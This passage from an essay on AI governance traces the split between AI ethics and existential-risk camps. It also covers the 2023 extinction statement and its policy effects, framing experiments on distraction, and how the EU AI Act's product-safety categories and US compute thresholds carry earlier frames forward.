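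Research on opaque models shows how the split could sustain itself. A student who wants to find out why a model makes its decisions can call the project "transparency" and submit it to FAccT, or call it "interpretability" and apply to a safety funder. The work might be nearly the same at first, but the student then meets one set of colleagues, cites their papers and learns which examples they take seriously. Five years later, switching would be hard. This is the increasing returns mechanism on a small scale, and it can operate without either side disliking the other.

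### Were "near-term" and "long-term" ever the right labels?

Some people did dislike the other side. In October 2016, Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many AI researchers had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of AI Now, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The complaint that extinction warnings are a distraction therefore predates the 2023 extinction statement by almost seven years.

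Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested distinguishing instead between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society. Under that division, presentists and futurists would mostly have been on the same side.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticised the race frame, also thought this division was a mistake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), they argued from path dependence that today's policies, research directions and collaborations could strongly affect outcomes much later, so anyone worried about the distant future should care about them. They also argued that people working on immediate problems could use the forecasts of those focused on the long term.

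Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made the most useful criticism, which was that the labels mixed up four separate questions:

- Does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Do its effects arrive soon or far in the future?
- Is it well understood or speculative?
- Could it be extreme in scale?

Many problems fall into different camps depending on the question. For example, today's software, which needs large amounts of data, could permanently change what people expect to keep private. This would be a long-term effect of present technology, and a researcher who has to choose between the two camps might never study it.

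The labels also led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey to show that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. But as two critics replied, Bostrom's case didn't depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

A later paper, *Bridging the gap*, proposed a way to cooperate without settling these disagreements. It borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For instance, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both want independent testing of AI models.

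None of these proposals ended the division. One reason may be that they came largely from the existential risk side. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Prunkl at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An ethics researcher could reasonably have seen such proposals as attempts at recruitment. A distinction is also hard to abolish once it determines where people publish and who pays them.

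### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. Its signatories warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). They also raised propaganda and job losses, but Gebru and several co-authors replied within days that the letter ignored harms already caused by AI companies.

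In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

None of the three company heads had signed the pause letter, which would have delayed their work by six months. The statement, by contrast, names a problem but gives no cause and no remedy beyond making it a priority. In Entman's terms it is only part of a frame, so people who wanted to ban superintelligence could easily sign it alongside people who were trying to build it.

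*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, commissioned the poll, and agreeing didn't require respondents to give anything up. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed.

Politicians quickly adopted the wording. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament.

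The clearest effect on policy was in Britain. On 29 March, the government published a "pro-innovation" plan that left AI to existing regulators. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce that would help the country build and use its own large models. The government's tone changed after the extinction statement, and Inforrm, a media law blog, observed that such claims seemed to have "jolted" Prime Minister Rishi Sunak into action. By autumn the taskforce's main job was to examine extreme risks, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the same month.

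Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concluded that Britain changed its "approach to AI governance" in this episode in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The sequence of events fits that conclusion, but the change was narrower than the quoted phrase suggests. The crisis mostly redirected a taskforce that was already funded. The government gained a new testing body and a diplomatic role, but it kept its March plan to rely on existing regulators and passed no AI law.

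The threat frame is also hard to separate from everything else that was happening. An earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), lists cheating students, job losses and striking Hollywood writers among the fears of the time. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on something after Brexit, and an AI summit gave him an opportunity.

By 2023, millions of people had used ChatGPT and could see how fast the technology was moving. Hinton left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers, and companies with a commercial interest in playing down the risk of extinction endorsed a warning about it. None of this had happened by 2016, when the White House heard a similar argument and set it aside.

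But an unprepared group couldn't have got a letter out in eight days. The Future of Life Institute had been organising AI researchers since a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), and had already run several open letters. Bostrom's book had supplied the arguments, and the fellowships and think tanks described earlier had supplied people in government. In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners' early start had not been enough to open a policy window, but it prepared them to use the one that ChatGPT opened.

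The ethics community also started early and had better connections. In October 2022, the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" built largely around that community's concerns. Coming first did not make the ethics agenda dominant in 2023, however. Biden's executive order that October included sections on civil rights and workers as well as safety tests for the most powerful models.

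### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Critics thought the ethics agenda had received less attention. *Nature*'s editors wrote in June 2023 that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* later disputed. Three versions of the complaint have since appeared, each based on a different mechanism.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, blames the split on a way of calculating the value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose a research programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The programme then saves 100 million lives on average. Once people accept this arithmetic, Loi and colleagues argue, no present injustice can compete, however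 well documented. They also point out that the probabilities are guesses, collected by asking experts about something that has never happened.

This is a good objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. It is weaker against worry about extinction as such, because that worry doesn't depend on counting future generations. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone means 80 million expected deaths. Someone could reject the 1 percent estimate, but they would be disputing the evidence rather than the moral mathematics.

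In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan blames the split on the interests of technology executives. O'Sullivan argues that by warning of catastrophe, they present themselves as the only people who can prevent it, while nobody talks about warehouse workers whose movements are tracked by algorithms. O'Sullivan points out that Biden's order placed its strongest obligations on the largest models.

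The AI Now Institute thinks warnings that AI could end the world work as advertising, because they make AI sound so powerful that investors should buy it and governments should keep it from China. It also argues that talk of existential risk has reduced the debate to whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the advertising theory very well. The Center for AI Safety helped draft California's SB 1047, and technology investors paid for a campaign against it. If warnings of catastrophe were good for business, investors should have been more willing to see them become law. The debate also still has more than two sides. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed AI professionals in 57 sessions in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of articles and posts. They found three main debates, one of which included whether to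 speed up or slow down. The others were about how people should build AI and whether it is a tool or something more like a mind.

#### What the experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people care less about its present harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

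Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, first in the study that introduced each question and then in the third study, which repeated all the questions.

| What participants rated | Scale | First study to ask | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
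| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If the warnings distracted people, all six figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

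This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. It has the usual limits of framing experiments, since participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, after a year in which they had probably seen many real ones. A more important limit is that ratings don't require people to choose between risks, so a person can give both extinction and biased policing nine out of ten. The experiments also asked some participants to rank risks, but the published article reports only the separate ratings. Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

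In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public activism, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Trippenbach's foundation wants to mobilise the public, so it has a practical reason to find out which messages work.

#### Officials' time and money

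When parliament has time for only one of two bills, a minister has to choose between them, even if both seem important. This is Page's point about constraints. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure officials' time or budgets, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their result leaves open questions about funding and regulatory attention.

There is little direct evidence on officials. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on AI safety research. That is far more than the Distributed AI Research Institute started with, but it shows crowding out only if the money would otherwise have gone to ethics. A donor worried mainly about catastrophe might well have spent it on pandemics instead.

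Bareis and colleagues claim that the catastrophic narrative is already "creating political lock-in effects". Their examples are von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's appointment to chair a European working group, SB 1047, and the access that Elon Musk and other technology billionaires had to Trump's administration. These examples show influence but not lock-in. A speech and an appointment are easy to reverse, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Trump revoked Biden's safety order on his first day back in office.

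The best example of crowding out may be the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a small office that the British government announced in November 2017 to advise on problems such as biased algorithms. In September 2023, while the taskforce on extreme risks was hiring quickly, ministers disbanded the centre's independent advisory board. The following February they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from the title. The same department ran the centre and the taskforce. This could have been an ordinary reorganisation, and only the department's budgets and staff lists would show whether people and money moved from one to the other.

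### What happened when governments dropped the word "safety"?

Governments have held four large AI summits in the series that began at Bletchley.

| Date | Place | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |

In Seoul, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, though 16 companies promised to publish safety plans for their most powerful models. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The organisers in New Delhi chose people, planet and progress as their themes.

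The summits' names partly reflect the hosts' priorities. France wanted investment for its own AI companies, and India wanted cheap access to the technology, so neither had much reason to keep Sunak's title. A summit is also a weak institution because it has no permanent staff who would lose their jobs if the next host changed the subject.

The safety institutes are a better test because they had staff. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on losing control of AI. Writing seven months later, Loi and colleagues describe its part in the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on a problem Bostrom had also written about, keeping AI systems to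 their operators' goals.

The American institute changed more. Its first director left in February 2025. The next month, the institute sent outside researchers a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. In June, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and to assess rival countries' AI. It kept the job of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

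In both countries, the renamed organisations kept testing dangerous capabilities, which security officials valued, but stopped working on fairness.

When governments stopped talking about extinction in 2025, present harms lost attention too, and bias was the first topic both institutes dropped. This bears on the dispute over whether talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms. If it had, those harms should have gained attention. The comparison is rough, because the Trump administration had its own reasons for being hostile to work on bias. But it suggests that the two agendas were competing less with each other than with economic growth and national security.

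### "AGI" and "superintelligence" as policy terms

AI Now traces the term "AGI" to 1997, when it distinguished a general intelligence from the narrow, rule-based programs of the time. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s. The term has never had an agreed definition. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in financial terms, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

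AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use by arguing that people won't organise to solve climate change and that AI has a better chance of solving it. Any present harm can look small if AGI is expected to solve everything. Loi and colleagues add that officials who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about "alignment", since anyone who asks how to align superhuman AI has already assumed that it will exist.

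These criticisms are about how people use the terms, and they hold whether or not AGI is close. AI Now went further, arguing in 2025 that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models". That description is much less accurate for the models of late 2026. A term can be vague and useful to salespeople and still refer to something real. A legislator who refused to discuss AGI because companies benefit from the word would repeat the White House's 2016 mistake in a new form.

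Vague terms cause more practical problems once governments use them with each other. The White House says China has accepted the term "super intelligence", but Trump and Xi discussed it in Shenzhen without defining it, and China's own term for general AI is also ambiguous. If the two governments ever promise to restrain superintelligence, the promise could apply to every chatbot in use today or only to a machine that neither government acknowledges building.

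## How do terms written into law carry early ideas forward?

Trump and Xi could discuss superintelligence without defining it because they weren't imposing duties on anyone. A law that imposes duties has to define its terms clearly enough for companies to tell whether it applies to them. Once legislators settle on a definition, others build on it. The regulator hires staff for each category in the law, and standards committees write technical tests. Companies train compliance officers to sort products into the same categories, and courts settle disputes about the boundaries. Later laws may borrow the definition to save time.

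Writing a frame into a legal definition is probably the most effective way to make it last. A law stays in force until somebody gathers enough votes to change it, whereas a slogan fades unless people keep repeating it. Anyone with a better definition also has to persuade people whose training, software and contracts depend on the existing one.

### A name from a funding proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant application in which John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for money for a summer project at Dartmouth College. They wanted to work on programming languages, artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves and several other problems, so they needed a name that covered everything. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term even in this first use. The name also distanced the project from cybernetics, the field the mathematician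 Norbert Wiener had founded to study how animals and machines control themselves through feedback. Bender is a well-known critic of the AI industry, but McCarthy gave a similar account, later writing that he had wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him.

The choice of the name "artificial intelligence" depended partly on academic rivalry, which has nothing to do with how governments should regulate software. Bender argues that the name makes separate systems for translation, chess and predicting protein shapes look like one technology. That objection is weaker now that a single model can translate, write code and describe photographs. But the name encouraged governments to write "AI strategies" and "AI laws" that covered all of these systems at once.

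Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, found that national strategies commonly defined AI as technology that does tasks ordinarily requiring human intelligence, and objected that this definition stretched policy to cover machines that might never exist. Much of that technology has since been developed, which weakens the objection to the broad definition.

The EU's AI Act keeps the term "artificial intelligence" but defines an AI system without mentioning intelligence. The definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A term can therefore stay in use for 70 years while legislators change what it means.

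### From "trustworthy AI" to product safety

Fifty-two outside experts, including academics, campaigners and company representatives, wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). They defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements for it to meet. The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission drew on them in its February 2020 White Paper, which set out plans to regulate AI, and most of the seven requirements became duties for "high-risk" systems in the AI Act.

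| Experts' requirement, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | AI Act's duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Data governance |
| Transparency | Information for users | Instructions and information for users |
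| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Checks for bias in data |
| Accountability | Record-keeping | Logs, documentation and quality management |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No separate duty | Voluntary codes |

The requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing lost its force on the way into law, perhaps because an inspector can't examine a single product for its effect on society. But the experts' phrase has lasted. The EU law that amended the Act in July 2026 again gave its purpose as promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

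An idea dropped in 2019 was also revived later. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts, complained that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", which described uses of AI that nobody should allow. Two years later, the Commission proposed banning several uses, including social scoring by governments.

The White Paper proposed new duties for AI only if it was used in a risky sector and in a risky way. For example, hospitals are a risky sector, but a mistake in appointment-scheduling software would rarely hurt anyone, so the duties wouldn't apply. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a street, were exceptions that would count as high-risk in any sector. Other designs were available at the time. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete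 ban, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification.

In April 2021, the Commission put its plans into a legal form that the EU had developed from 1985 onwards for goods such as toys and machines. It works in five steps:

1. A law states in general terms what a safe product must do.
2. Standards committees turn this into technical specifications.
3. The manufacturer checks its product against them, sometimes with an outside inspector.
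4. The manufacturer adds a CE mark and can sell the product throughout the EU.
5. National authorities look for unsafe products already on sale.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts 29 directives in this framework, most of them about particular products. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), much of the draft Act's wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety. If an early idea shaped the AI Act, it was the EU's old idea of a safe product at least as much as any recent writing about AI.

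*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains that the proposal sorted AI into levels of risk by how people use it. It banned some uses and imposed heavy duties on high-risk ones. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, such as a medical device, or because its use was on a list of sensitive ones, such as hiring or policing. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Commission has never published a method for calculating risk, although the word "risk" implies a calculation. Legislators mostly decided in advance which uses belonged on the list.

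The Commission knew that product law might fit AI badly, and its White Paper had described the problems. Product safety law covered goods but generally not services. It focused on dangers present when a product went on sale, although software keeps changing afterwards. It also left unclear who was responsible if another company added AI later. The White Paper nevertheless assumed that humans "determine and programme the goals" of an AI system, which suits a manufacturer that knows what its product is for.

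### Models with no single purpose

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. People can ask the same model to write a poem, rank job applicants or look for security flaws. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that sold it as recruitment software would have had to meet the high-risk duties, but the company that trained it might have had none, even if a fault came from the training.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) is only half right in attributing the categories that followed to a "ChatGPT frenzy". The Council, which represents the member governments, had put general-purpose AI into its drafts by November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added its own category, the "foundation model", in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

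The Council wanted to apply adapted versions of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but the final Act has a separate chapter for it. Every company that provides a general-purpose model has to document it, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company also has to assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

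A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learned from, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is well above the EU's threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that this threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Act's other wording gives no cutoff as clear. In July 2025, the Commission also began using 10²³ FLOPs as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

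Political scientists such as Kathleen Thelen call this kind of change *layering*, in which legislators add new rules without replacing the old ones. It is often easier than replacement because the people who depend on the old rules don't have to give anything up. But it left the AI Act with two ideas of where danger comes from. The older part ties danger to what a system is used for, and the newer part ties it to how powerful the model is. This gap can leave responsibility unclear. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the legal argument that the chapter on models puts duties on developers but doesn't settle who answers for harm once a model is in use.

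### What the Digital Omnibus kept

The first big test of these categories came before most of the high-risk duties applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to start. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

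The official reason for the delay was that standards committees and national authorities were late. Product safety law depends on both, so the template the Commission borrowed in 2021 helped cause the delay. Legislators could have replaced the detailed duties with something that didn't need new standards, but they chose to wait. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They had applied since August 2025, so the newest part of the law began to apply before the part it was added to.

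The European Parliament approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The two members in charge of it gave different but accurate descriptions of the bill in Parliament's *AI Act* press release on the vote. One said that they were "pressing the pause button", and the other said that they had extended deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators layered it onto the existing list of banned practices by inserting points (ba) and (bb). The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban took effect on 2 December.

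This ban extends beyond a system's intended purpose, a concept from product safety. It covers an app designed to undress people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures with it and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Legislators kept the category of banned practices but changed how a system could fall into it.

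The Omnibus put most of the rules for AI-enabled machines under the machinery law because manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy both that law and the AI Act. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. This change returns AI regulation for machines to the product law it was modelled on.

Whether this is lock-in depends on what people mean by leaving the established option. The AI Act's categories survived a determined effort to reduce regulation, and companies had already started preparing for them. But most companies hadn't yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so repeal would have been less disruptive in 2026 than it will be in 2030. The categories may have survived more because EU laws are hard to pass. The Commission has to propose a repeal, and both Parliament and the member governments have to agree. Most legislators may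 also still have thought the categories were sensible.

Layering can eventually change which part of a law matters most. The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for most of the older product rules. If the AI Office gains staff and cases while the high-risk duties are delayed further, the chapter that legislators added late could become the most important part of the law without anyone repealing the rest.

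### How "frontier" became a number

Companies and researchers use "frontier" for the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Britain soon had a Frontier AI Taskforce. The word is relative, so a model can be at the frontier one year and ordinary two years later, but American lawmakers defined it by a fixed amount of computing.

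| Measure | Legal term | Training threshold | Additional test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | 10²⁶ | Lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Covered model | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier model | 10²⁶ | More duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Newsom signed it |
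| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier model | 10²⁶ | Narrowed to large developers | Hochul signed it |

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal duty to report safety tests ended, but the order's size threshold for models survived in state law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the largest models. Investors had also fought the bill hard. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold to identify large models but imposes very different duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

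This is partly because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both California bills. New York's legislators also tried to write a law that companies could follow alongside California's, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the two closer. Each use of the number made it more convenient for the next state to use it, which is a fairly pure example of increasing returns.

Accuracy is a weaker explanation for keeping the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grew about twentyfold between Biden's order in October 2023 and New York's law in December 2025, but the threshold stayed the same. Thelen and others call this *drift*, in which a rule stays the same while changes around it alter its effect.

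*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that in April 2025 only two publicly available models had passed the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, while about 30 had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It forecast that 81 models would exceed the American threshold and 165 the European one by the end of 2028. A law meant to cover a few exceptional models would then cover dozens of ordinary ones. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶, but at the same rate of growth, this would delay the increase in covered models by only about 20 months.

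Legislators expected this problem. The Commission can update the EU's threshold without a new law, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year. If both governments leave their numbers unchanged for several more years, that would be better evidence of inertia than the history so far.

Both thresholds also reflect how developers built AI in 2023, when they improved models mainly by training them for longer. Newer systems can give better answers by using more computing power while they work on each one. *Beyond Training* found that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's counted this additional computing. A company could therefore train a model just below the limit and run it for hours on each difficult problem.

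Measuring AI by training compute has spread further than either number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a set amount of compute, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOPs. Three of the four also set a lower limit, between 10²² and 10²⁵, above which governments would license or monitor training. Both limits vary by a factor of 1,000 across these proposals, but all of them are set in training compute.

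### The case for copying

Borrowing a familiar template can be good lawmaking. An inspector who already checks insulin pumps is well placed to check the AI inside one. Manufacturers know what a CE mark requires, and courts have spent decades interpreting the EU's product rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module within that system and notes that at least ten other EU laws may apply to the same AI agent. A completely new vocabulary would have made it harder for these laws to work together.

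The EU's treaties also limited the choice. They give the EU broad power to harmonise internal market rules but no equally broad power to protect fundamental rights. Regulating AI as a product was the safest legal route, so chance played little part in the decision.

Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and small companies can tell immediately that they're exempt. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) repeats the criticism that the numbers are arbitrary, but speed limits are arbitrary too. The bigger weakness is that regulators mostly rely on companies to report their own figures.

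If legislators had copied the template out of inertia, we would expect them to have kept it even where it fitted badly. The EU's record is mixed. Lawmakers gave general-purpose models their own chapter instead of forcing them into the high-risk list, and they wrote the nudification ban to reach beyond a product's intended purpose. Both choices suggest that they noticed a problem and dealt with it. But they still rely on technical standards for high-risk AI, even after the committees failed to finish them on time.

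### If the first definition had been different

A law about automated decisions would have covered some harms that AI laws miss. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple income averaging to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. A similar scheme could fall outside the AI Act, whose definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions covers any technology, however simple, that helps federal officials make decisions or replaces their judgment. But a law limited to automated decisions would have barely applied to chatbots, fake intimate images or a model that helps criminals attack a hospital.

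A definition based on dangerous abilities would have worked best for the model that finds security flaws. It would apply even if the developer trained the model cheaply and described it as a tool for defending networks. An intended-purpose test could miss the model, and so could a compute threshold if the model was small. But somebody has to test a model for dangerous abilities before knowing whether such a law applies to it, and in 2021 there were few reliable tests.

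*AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes a definition based on how far a system operates without human supervision. This definition would cover a modest model that runs a company's accounts by itself for a week, but not a powerful one that answers a single dangerous question. Current EU law has no separate category for agents. The Omnibus's list of codes for the bodies that inspect high-risk AI puts "Agentic AI" last, under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes".

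## When do established frames give way?

When EU legislators amended the AI Act, they mostly added new categories and kept the old ones. Many policies change gradually like this for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both patterns with one theory, punctuated equilibrium. They took the name from a theory in biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

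### Policy images and friendly venues

Baumgartner and Jones call the way people understand and discuss a policy its *policy image*. A *venue* is an institution with authority over the policy, such as a committee, an agency or a court. If most people think a subject is technical and settled, they leave it to specialists, who can then run it from one friendly venue. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a *policy monopoly*.

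The image and the venue reinforce each other. Suppose the defence ministry is in charge of AI because most people see AI as a contest with China. A hospital association that wants protection from cyberattacks has to ask the defence ministry, whose analysts reply that the best protection is to stay ahead of China. The request leads to no action, so journalists have little to report and most people keep seeing AI as a contest. Other ministries therefore have no reason to claim the subject.

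Critics can start by attacking either the image or the venue, and each success makes the next more likely. If they persuade a few journalists that the real issue is patient safety, the parliament's health committee has a reason to hold a hearing. The hearing produces more news stories, and the justice committee then wants its own hearing. Critics can also go to court first and use a ruling to get journalists' attention.

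This is the same kind of feedback as in the Polya urn, but it now works against the established frame. Increasing returns can therefore explain both a frame's long survival and its sudden collapse, which makes the theory hard to use for prediction. Large campaigns don't always produce sudden change. The political scientist Michael Givel found none in American states' tobacco policies between 1990 and 2003, despite a major effort to change them.

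### How nuclear power lost its image

Nuclear power in the United States was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. After the Second World War, Congress put atomic energy under one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The agency had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech helped give the technology a hopeful image, and for years few outsiders challenged it.

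Baumgartner and Jones measured that image by coding the titles of magazine articles according to whether someone in the nuclear industry would have been pleased to see them. Favourable titles outnumbered critical ones in the 1950s, but critical titles overtook them in the late 1960s and stayed ahead. Congressional hearings also became more frequent and more critical, and committees that had left the subject to the Joint Committee began to hold hearings of their own.

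Critics also used the courts, and in 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider environmental damage properly when it licensed reactors. Congress broke up the agency in 1974, giving safety regulation to a separate body, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident happened in March 1979, after the monopoly had collapsed. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The nuclear case suggests that a crisis isn't always necessary, although critics who have already prepared, like the AI safety campaigners of 2023, can make better use of one.

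The magazine titles are a crude measure, though, and the order of events doesn't prove that the new image caused the new policy. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, but they also had economic reasons. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected, and reactors had become very expensive to build. The economic and political explanations overlap, because some of the extra cost came from safety rules that critics had won.

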